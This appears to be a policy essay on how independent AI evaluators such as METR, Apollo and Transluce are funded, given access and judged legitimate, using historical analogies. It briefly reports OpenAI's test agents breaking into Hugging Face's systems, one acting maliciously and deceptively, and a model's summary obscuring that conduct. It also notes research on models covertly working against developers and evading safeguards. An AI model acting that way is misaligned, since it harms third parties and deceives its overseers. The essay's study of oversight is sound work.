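In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, later examined about a week of the agents' activity. The records were far too long for people to read, so the two groups used AI models to go through them. METR estimated that this took about $400,000 worth of tokens at the prices customers pay, which OpenAI covered. Twelve investigations of that size in a year would use $4.8 million in tokens, about as much as METR had wanted for a whole line of work in 2026.

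OpenAI's real cost was probably lower than $400,000, because the price to customers includes a profit margin. Tokens therefore cost a developer less to give than they would cost an evaluator to buy. Donated tokens also tie the evaluator to the developer's own products. METR did most of the analysis with an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. It found that the model's summaries could be misleading, and one did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no specific evidence that the model had done this on purpose. An evaluator with its own money could at least have paid to use another company's model to check OpenAI's, if OpenAI had allowed it.

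Nobody has to account for free tokens as carefully as for cash, either. In March 2026 attackers stole a digital key that gave METR access to public AI models and used $600,000 worth of credits, 1.5 times what METR needed to investigate the Hugging Face incident. METR was not paying for the credits, and *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that nobody noticed for weeks. A bill would probably have alerted someone sooner.

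The larger problem is that a developer can stop supplying tokens whenever it likes. METR can truthfully say that no developer pays it, but may still have to wonder whether a harsh report will mean fewer tokens next year. A government or a foundation could remove this worry by buying the tokens at the normal price, so that METR no longer relied on a favour from developers. This may be unpopular, because it would send public or charitable money to the developers.

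### When the audited company chooses and pays

Illinois has developers hire their own auditors. It bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which prevents the crudest kind of pressure, but a developer can still hire a different auditor next time.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, pays its auditor $2 million a year whatever the report says. The auditor finds that Larkfield has not been monitoring its large business customers. If the auditor expects to keep Larkfield as a client for another nine years, it has $18 million in future fees to consider when wording the finding, even if nobody at Larkfield threatens it. The auditor's other clients will also read the summary, and may reconsider whether to keep using the auditor.

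Several recent American proposals would license independent verification organizations, private bodies that check developers against safety outcomes set by the government. Here too, the developer would typically select and pay the organization that certifies it. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as the key flaw in such schemes. Verifiers would compete for developers' business, and supporters expect this competition to make them good at their job, but a developer may prefer the verifier that is easiest to satisfy.

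One reply is that reputation matters too, since a certificate from a verifier known for passing everybody is worth little to a bank deciding whose model to buy. OpenAI seems to have chosen well when it had a free choice. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called them credible partners but criticised OpenAI for falling short of an earlier promise. The same freedom would let OpenAI, or a less careful company, pick weaker assessors later.

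The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private firm audit their pollution every year. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system.

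For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plants could not choose their auditors or set their pay. Technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

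To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had independent teams measure the pollution in both groups. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a chimney, but the independent teams found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

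This is much better evidence than a comparison of countries or industries, because chance decided which plants got the new system. But it has limits as evidence about AI. The researchers introduced the central pool, the lottery, the repeat measurements and the bonus for accuracy together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement. The experiment therefore doesn't show that paying auditors from a pool is enough on its own.

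The repeat measurements would also be harder to copy. A second inspector can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, and someone could rerun an auditor's tests on an AI model and compare the scores. But much of an AI audit is judgement about whether a company's precautions are adequate, and two honest auditors may disagree about that. The lottery needs a reasonable number of auditors who could each do the job. With only a handful of qualified bodies, several of them already working with the developers, a draw might often select the firm the developer would have picked anyway.

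The dirtiest plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report. If no official reads the audits, as could happen in Illinois, honest auditors will achieve much less.

### Insurance as an alternative

The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance in place of licensed verifiers. A developer would have to hold a policy that pays people harmed by its models. The insurer would want to know how dangerous the models are because it would lose money if it underestimated the risk, whereas a verifier that passes an unsafe developer has already collected its fee.

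Suppose the law requires Larkfield to carry $1 billion of cover, and an insurer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, and it sets the premium somewhat above that. If nobody at Larkfield is monitoring the large business customers, the real chance might be 3 per cent and the expected loss $30 million. The insurer would then be undercharging by $20 million a year, so it has good reason to spend a few million checking whether the monitoring happens. Larkfield also has a reason to fix the monitoring, because this would lower its premium.

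This is an attractive answer to the conflict of interest. Larkfield would still pay and could still shop around for an insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose money on claims. It works best for harms that are fairly frequent and easy to trace, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, because insurers would soon have enough claims to know which developers cause those harms.

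Insurance works less well for the rare disasters that worry people most. An insurer with a $1 billion limit loses $1 billion whether the accident costs $1 billion or $50 billion. It has no financial reason to prevent the other $49 billion in losses, so it will not pay for tests that separate a bad accident from a catastrophe. Raising the limit helps only until the sum is more than insurers can pay. The United States had this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators carry private insurance, but the law also caps their liability because no insurer would cover the worst case. Insurers would also have no claims to fear from a catastrophe that killed most people, because nobody would be left to file them.

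Insurers would also begin with very little data. They set motor premiums from millions of past accidents, but there have been few serious AI incidents so far. An insurer that cannot measure the risk may charge every developer the same high price or write exclusions into the policy, and neither requires it to test a model. If it does test one, it has no particular reason to publish the results, because they help it price the risk better than its competitors. A legislature could require publication and forbid exclusions, but it would then be regulating the evaluations, which supporters of insurance had hoped to leave to the market.

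None of this makes the proposal bad. An insurer that checks for common failures would free other evaluators to focus on the worst ones, but somebody would still have to pay those evaluators.

### Levies and general taxation

An industry levy comes closest to the Gujarat design. The law would require developers to pay into a common fund, and a public body would appoint the evaluators and pay them from it. In the nuclear industry, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses, and those companies do not choose their inspectors. Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies borrows from the commission's resident inspectors, who work full-time at the plants. Developers have been quicker to adopt embedded evaluators than fees to fund them.

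A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would cost developers little. A developer with revenues of $10 billion would pay $10 million a year. Seven developers of that size would together pay $70 million a year, about as much as METR's donors promised in its six months of fundraising. A start-up with revenues of $5 million would owe $5,000, or nothing if the law exempted small firms.

A fund financed by a levy on revenue grows when developers sell more, so a finding that keeps a popular model off the market would slightly reduce the evaluators' own budget. A fixed charge for each new model would avoid this, but it would fall harder on smaller companies. A few large payers would also have a strong interest in who runs the fund and how high the rate is. The large farmers had influence over the poor rate, and they could benefit from it without choosing the overseers themselves.

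General taxation spreads the cost so widely that no developer can threaten to withhold its share. It is also fair, because a serious failure would harm members of the public who never bought the product. But the funding then depends on ministers and legislators, who may cut it when money is short or the findings are inconvenient. An agency funded only by the government is no more financially independent than a nonprofit with a single large donor, although it has to explain its budget in public.

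Funding evaluations from national taxes repeats the parish problem on a larger scale. The most capable models come from a few countries and are sold in most others, so a government that pays for good evaluations also protects people abroad who pay nothing towards them. Each country therefore has some reason to wait for another to pay. Even so, the British government runs its own institute and helps to fund METR, an American nonprofit that mostly studies American companies.

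## Access to what the old institution knows

Even a well-funded outside evaluator depends on evidence that the developer holds. The developer keeps the records of how it trained a model, and of what the model did when staff used it, on its own computers, and some important facts exist only in employees' memories. In the 1530s the English Crown used the law to get information that only the Church had, whereas AI evaluators have mostly had to negotiate for access.

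### The Crown's survey of 1535

In 1534 Parliament gave the Crown a yearly tax of one tenth of the income of every church post and religious house. The government did not know those incomes, so early in 1535 it appointed bishops, local gentry and officials as commissioners in each county to find out. They could question the clergy under oath and inspect their account books. Their returns make up the *Valor Ecclesiasticus*, Latin for "church valuation". For each monastery, the commissioners listed the lands, rents and tithes, then subtracted certain fixed costs to get its taxable net income.

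The tax also determined what the commissioners left out. A monastery could deduct alms only if it had to give them in perpetuity on behalf of a named benefactor, so the commissioners had no reason to record what the monks gave by choice, such as leftovers from their table. This is why historians' estimates of total alms are almost three times the recorded figure. The commissioners also tended to undervalue land that the monks farmed themselves, which had no tenant and so no rent to copy out.

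Officials with full legal powers missed at least half of the monks' charity because their instructions were about taxable income. Anyone planning to replace that charity would have needed a different survey. An AI evaluator who cannot choose the questions may have the same problem, no matter how many files the developer shares.

The monks had good reason to dislike the survey. Parliament closed the houses with incomes under £200 in 1536, and the commissioners' figures showed which houses those were. A developer may similarly worry that evidence it shares for a safety review will end up helping a regulator, a rival or someone suing it.

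The Crown was in a much stronger position than an AI evaluator. It chose its own commissioners, and abbots could not refuse them. The commissioners could check much of what they assessed by walking the fields and questioning tenants. An unreleased AI model runs on its developer's servers, and the developer decides who can use it, for how long and in which version. The nearest modern equivalent of the Crown's power is in the EU's AI Act. When the AI Office evaluates a model under Article 92, the European Commission can request access to it, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. No American evaluator has a comparable power.

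### From the public product to the training records

An evaluator with the least access has only what the public has. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that METR has evaluated several Chinese models without help from their developers. Tests like these show what a product does but often not why. Suppose the chatbot made by Larkfield, the invented developer, refuses to help with a biological weapon. The model itself may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference would matter a great deal if someone stole the model, because the thief could run it without the filter.

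Evaluators learn more from model versions that customers never see. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. Some evaluators also get the raw chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. Even when a model behaves perfectly, its notes may include a suspicion that it is being tested. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. Each company then approved what METR could disclose.

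Evaluators can learn things from training records that they cannot learn by testing the finished model. Developers publish their models' scores on tests of alignment, meaning how far a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on these tests. Suppose Larkfield's model answers 990 of 1,000 test questions honestly. An evaluator with access to the training data might find 900 of the 1,000 questions in it, almost word for word, and would then know that the score is weak evidence that the model is honest in other situations.

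Staff can explain what the records leave out, such as which results surprised them and which tests they dropped. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, in which more access should support firmer conclusions. At level one, which they recommend as a baseline for all frontier developers, an auditor spends a limited time on particular systems. At level two, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, the auditor sees much more private information, looks at the company as a whole and relies less on the company's own claims. At level four, the auditor checks continuously and closely enough to rule out deception. The agreements that developers made in the autumn of 2026 all fall far short of level four.

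### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had got into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic said it would bring outside evaluators into the company. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI signed up four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

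The table compares three of these agreements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's position at Anthropic, Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, and Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
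| Time and people | Six people; METR's first assessment took eleven weeks | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | First assessment: how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; some staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and records |
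| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | None on the findings themselves, which Anthropic cannot veto | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results about internal-only models |
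| What evaluators may say about the limits | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm something | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

METR has more freedom to choose its questions at OpenAI than Transluce does. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The agreement specifies which run METR will study and what access it gets, but METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.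 Goodfire plans to publish some findings, but its work is better counted as help for the developer than as a check on it.

OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends. It can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable concerns, but abbots had no similar power to approve the king's commissioners.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. This committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and will receive Transluce's unredacted report. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the published terms do not give anyone outside OpenAI the final decision.

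The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious limit. Developers often use their newest models for their own research long before releasing them, so some of the most important risks arise inside the company. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving OpenAI's engineers, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo's rule about staff conversations has a similar effect. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which should discourage OpenAI from declining. OpenAI has also approved a list of employees in advance for contact with Apollo. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches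 the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before the conversation turns to substance. An employee with a serious worry about the company may well decide not to approach them.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations.

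The AI Evaluator Forum, whose independence Bak-Coleman questions, publishes a general standard for outside evaluations called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for access, independence and transparency. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If every evaluator kept such a record, readers could compare the pilots and see which developers had been more open, though the record wouldn't improve poor conditions.

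On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot's work. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said this could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. EconoTimes reports no access that OpenAI granted in November and later withdrew, so the dispute may be about how narrowly OpenAI reads the agreement. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, but it signed anyway, probably because limited access seemed better than none.

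Anthropic's agreement with METR is more generous, and Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, who have desks in the banks they oversee. Those examiners work for a regulator with a legal right to see the bank's records, but METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access and funding.

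### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator with unusually good access can learn a great deal, though little of it may reach the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work.

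METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

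METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's pace rose by 90 per cent, and AI accounts for about 70 percentage points of that. Without AI, the pace would have risen by about 20 per cent.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR included a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

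Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. METR found none that would. The public has this conclusion, probably the most worrying one in the report, without the evidence for it.

Every published estimate is above 1, so the public data support the claim that Anthropic has sped up. The size of the change is much less clear, since 1.1 would be hard to notice and 2.9 would be almost a tripling. To accept that the pace has roughly doubled and that AI is the main cause, the reader has to give some weight to METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. The reader has some reason to do so, because METR could say when its conclusions depended on redacted material and Anthropic could not veto those conclusions. But METR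 also said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different answer.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, used the public version to judge that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The public evidence was therefore enough for an informed reader to take a position, though someone who works with the report's authors may be readier than most to trust them.

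METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

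Anthropic's "less than two" was accurate for a figure of 1.97, and an auditor who checked only for accuracy might well have passed it. Most readers would probably have imagined a lower number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed from current models.

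### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews help only if employees feel able to speak. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

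The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes informing an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids. Whatever happened, other employees now have a reason to ask a manager before they answer an evaluator's question. The list of approved contacts that OpenAI introduced with the November pilots may reassure the people on it that they are allowed to talk, but it does nothing for other employees.

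California's SB 53 gives safety staff limited protection when they report a serious danger. It covers reports to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities or to someone in the company with the power to investigate, but it does not mention private evaluators such as METR. A legislature that wants outside evaluators to get honest answers could extend the protection to staff who report to them.

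### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A report explaining exactly how a safeguard failed might help someone else get past it. The redactions in METR's assessment raise a less obvious problem, because details of what made Anthropic's research faster could also speed up its competitors, and many people who want outside evaluation also want AI development to slow down.

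Each outside body with access also gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported two security incidents earlier that year. In March, thieves stole the key to its AI credits. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nothing sensitive was taken in either incident, but it regarded both as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

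The security argument is weaker when evaluators work inside the developer. METR uses Anthropic's equipment and Transluce uses OpenAI's, so the most sensitive files can stay with the developer. Evaluators can also limit what their own colleagues know. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. The information may not be safe with the developers anyway. In early December, EconoTimes carried a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems were highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers.

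These precautions make it safer to show evidence to an evaluator, but they don't settle what the evaluator should be able to publish. Cotra argues for publishing much more. Researchers have no agreed method for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, so an evaluator's private verdict can't be based on one. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot check the reasoning or improve on it, and the field will struggle to develop standards that anyone could audit against.

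This is persuasive for the evidence behind a major conclusion, such as METR's finding on bottlenecks. It is much less persuasive for the details of a weakness in a safeguard, because the public can judge how serious the weakness is without them. But Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive in METR's reports, and it has an interest in the answer. OpenAI has promised not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo would find it hard to prove why OpenAI had asked for one.

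Someone else could decide, or at least see the full evidence. Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's unredacted report. This would resemble the Crown's method in 1535, because the evidence would go to an authority that can compel its disclosure. Members of Congress would still need experts to interpret the evidence and would have to keep it secure.

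### Why access is not enough

Even complete access does not guarantee good evidence, a point that gives Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) its title. For example, later in 1535 Henry VIII's chief minister, Thomas Cromwell, sent a separate group of visitors to inspect the monks' conduct. They had the authority to enter any monastery and question everyone in it. They travelled fast, knew what findings Cromwell wanted, and reported a great deal of sexual misconduct. In 1536 commissions made up largely of local gentry went to many of the smaller monasteries and often spoke well of the monks. Historians have distrusted the visitors' reports ever since.

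An evaluator can also have full access to poor data. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI models. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The survey was little help in judging the overall risk because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions and the lack of detail in the answers it allowed, so METR could have read every reply without learning much more.

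Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, adds that reviewers need expertise suited to the particular system, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. To repeat a test, an evaluator may need the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. With AI agents, the software around the model also matters. Solaiman points out that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who has every detail of the model but tests it without the software its developer uses may seriously underestimate what it can do.

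## Why the public accepts or rejects the new body

An evaluator with money, staff and good access can still publish a report that everyone ignores. To have any effect, the evaluator also needs legitimacy, which means that people accept its right to do its job and believe that its findings count.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model from Larkfield, the invented developer, is too dangerous to release. Larkfield might dispute the evaluator's legal authority, saying that no law gives it a say in the release. It might question the evaluator's independence because the director used to work for a competitor. It could also dispute the evaluator's competence, arguing that the testers misread their own results, or the fairness of the procedure, complaining that Larkfield had no chance to correct errors before publication. Any of these objections could be true on its own, and each needs a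 different remedy. For example, a legislature can give the evaluator legal authority with a single act, but the act won't improve the evaluator's tests.

### The rising of 1536

An act of Parliament authorized Henry VIII to close the smaller monasteries, but people in the north of England rebelled anyway. In October 1536 a crowd at Louth, in Lincolnshire, drove off the royal commissioners who had come to close a monastery there. About 20,000 men in the county took up arms. They soon dispersed, but the revolt spread to Yorkshire and beyond as the Pilgrimage of Grace, the largest rebellion against a Tudor monarch. The royal army that met the rebels near Doncaster was far too small to fight them. The king's representatives persuaded them to go home by promising an amnesty and a fair hearing, but the Crown did not keep those promises.

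Historians still disagree about what the rebels wanted. Richard Hoyle emphasises heavy taxes and, above all, rumours that the king would seize the valuables of parish churches or even pull the churches down. Michael Bush thinks people feared the economic effects of closing the monasteries. Peyton ran the first statistical test of these explanations, but it could only compare taxes with the monasteries' economic role because the rumours can't now be measured.

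The study compares parishes, because the men of a parish usually took up arms or stayed at home together. Peyton used Bush's account of the rebel armies to identify more than fifty places where rebels mustered, as well as the homes of the gentlemen who joined them. Figures for the income that monasteries drew from each parish in rents and tithes come from the survey of 1535. The main models cover about a thousand parishes and estimate how the chance of a muster varied with the value of monastic land, after allowing for tithes, recorded alms, the income of any local monastery, the level of taxation and its change since 1332, the size of nearby towns, and geography.

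Peyton also modelled how quickly each parish rose, counting the days from the arrival of news of Louth to the first muster. Peyton estimated the arrival date by assuming that news travelled 50 kilometres a day by road and 80 by ship.

Monastic land was the only variable that consistently predicted revolt. Parishes with more of it were more likely to revolt, and did so sooner. Doubling the value of monastic land in a parish was associated with a risk of revolt about 10 per cent higher at any given moment. Taxes predicted revolt less well. Heavily taxed parishes were more likely to contain the home of a rebel gentleman but not clearly more likely to hold a muster, and the parishes where taxes had risen most were, if anything, less rebellious.

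Revolt was also more likely where monasteries held more outlying land, most of which was rented to tenants, and less likely where they held more land right around the monastery, much of which was worked by hired labourers. Peyton's preferred explanation is that tenants feared eviction or harsher terms. Monks changed their rents slowly, but with prices rising, an unknown buyer might demand a much larger fee to take up or renew a tenancy. Monasteries also bought their tenants' grain, and some northerners feared that their rents would now go to the king and never come back.

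In most of the models with every control, the land result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so a pattern at least that strong could appear up to one time in ten even if land made no difference. The land result may also reflect rural population that the records miss. The survey left out most of the monks' alms, but the alms it did record also tended to be associated with musters, so poor people may well have fought for their alms too.

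Still, there is better evidence that the rebels were moved by a threat to their livelihood than by the loss of charity. In the Lake Counties they also demanded lower tithes, some of which supported large monasteries, even though monks from some of those monasteries were helping to rally them. People could apparently resent the monks as tithe collectors and still want them as landlords.

The Crown anticipated opposition from the monks and nuns and used pensions to soften it, but it offered tenants nothing similar. Anyone moving AI evaluation out of developers could make a similar mistake by negotiating only with the developers. Many other people's incomes depend on a model's release, including small firms that have built products on it and employees who hold shares. They may not care who runs the tests, but they will care a great deal if a new body can delay a release for an unknown length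 of time. A published deadline for each review would remove much of that fear, though it would make reviews somewhat less thorough.

### Clergy who welcomed the New Deal

American churches reacted very differently in the 1930s, when the federal government took over much of the country's poor relief under the New Deal. *The real Depression* (Greene, 2016) reports that by 1930 private charities, most of them religious, supplied 76 per cent of relief spending in Memphis, Tennessee. The Salvation Army there served 1,700 meals in December 1929 and 10,250 in March 1931. It drained its swimming pool so that homeless people could sleep in it.

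National income fell by more than half between 1929 and 1932. Churches kept receiving about the same share of it, so they lost half their income just as need peaked, and they cut charity first. The president of the Southern Baptist Convention admitted in 1930 that the churches were "putting off the Lord's cause" while they dealt with their other creditors. Even conservative ministers began asking the federal government to help. After it did, total aid in Memphis rose from 88 cents a person in 1931 to $7.21 in 1934.

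In *Let's Remember History, When Religious Institutions Welcomed Government Support*, Greene gives three main reasons why clergy approved of the New Deal. The Depression had drained their ability to help. Many acknowledged that churches had never cared adequately even for the few people they considered deserving. And many saw it as their own Christian principles put into practice by the only institution that could raise enough money. Some looked forward to concentrating on evangelism again.

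In September 1935 Roosevelt wrote to the nation's clergy to ask about conditions in their communities and where the government could serve people better (*President Roosevelt Seeks Feedback on New Deal Programs*; Roosevelt, 1935). More than 30,000 of them replied, and Greene describes the response as overwhelmingly enthusiastic. A few years later, Time magazine reported that the letter had produced "an extraordinary number of blasts at the New Deal". Both descriptions could be fair, since even a small minority of 30,000 replies would include many angry letters. The clergy also chose whether to reply, so the letters are a poor guide to what the average minister thought.

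Greene's essay also rebuts the claim that the New Deal destroyed a thriving system of church charity, so both essays dwell on the failures of church charity. But they also record dissent. Some white southerners worried that federal programmes would undermine segregation. Black southerners asked Washington to protect them from the racist local officials who handed out the aid, which was a complaint about fair procedure rather than about the government's right to provide relief.

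Comparing the Pilgrimage of Grace with the churches' support for the New Deal suggests that a transfer meets less resistance when the old provider admits that it cannot cope, because the people most likely to lead the opposition are then asking for the change themselves. Two cases cannot prove this, and they also differ in what the state took. Henry VIII took the monasteries' property, whereas Roosevelt took nothing from the churches and brought in a great deal of new money. The churches would surely have been less enthusiastic if they had been asked to hand over their buildings, however bad their finances.

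AI developers have made only part of this admission. By mid-September 2026, the heads of several companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had publicly called for embedded evaluators. Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. It thus admits that outsiders have no good way to check its testing, but not that the testing is bad.

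Developers who welcome outside evaluators are conceding much less than the churches did. A church with no money needed someone else to feed people. A developer that the public doesn't fully trust needs a credible outside observer, but it can keep doing its own testing. The developers' present welcome is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat an evaluator with the power to stop a release.

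### The dispute over METR

Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator. His proposal, with its comparison to bank supervisors, drew a fierce reply from the newsletter writer SE Gyges. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small for the job and, above all, too close to the company.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges thinks this understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have a conflict of interest, and by that standard METR would probably have to step aside.

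*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports two ties between outside evaluators and AI developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

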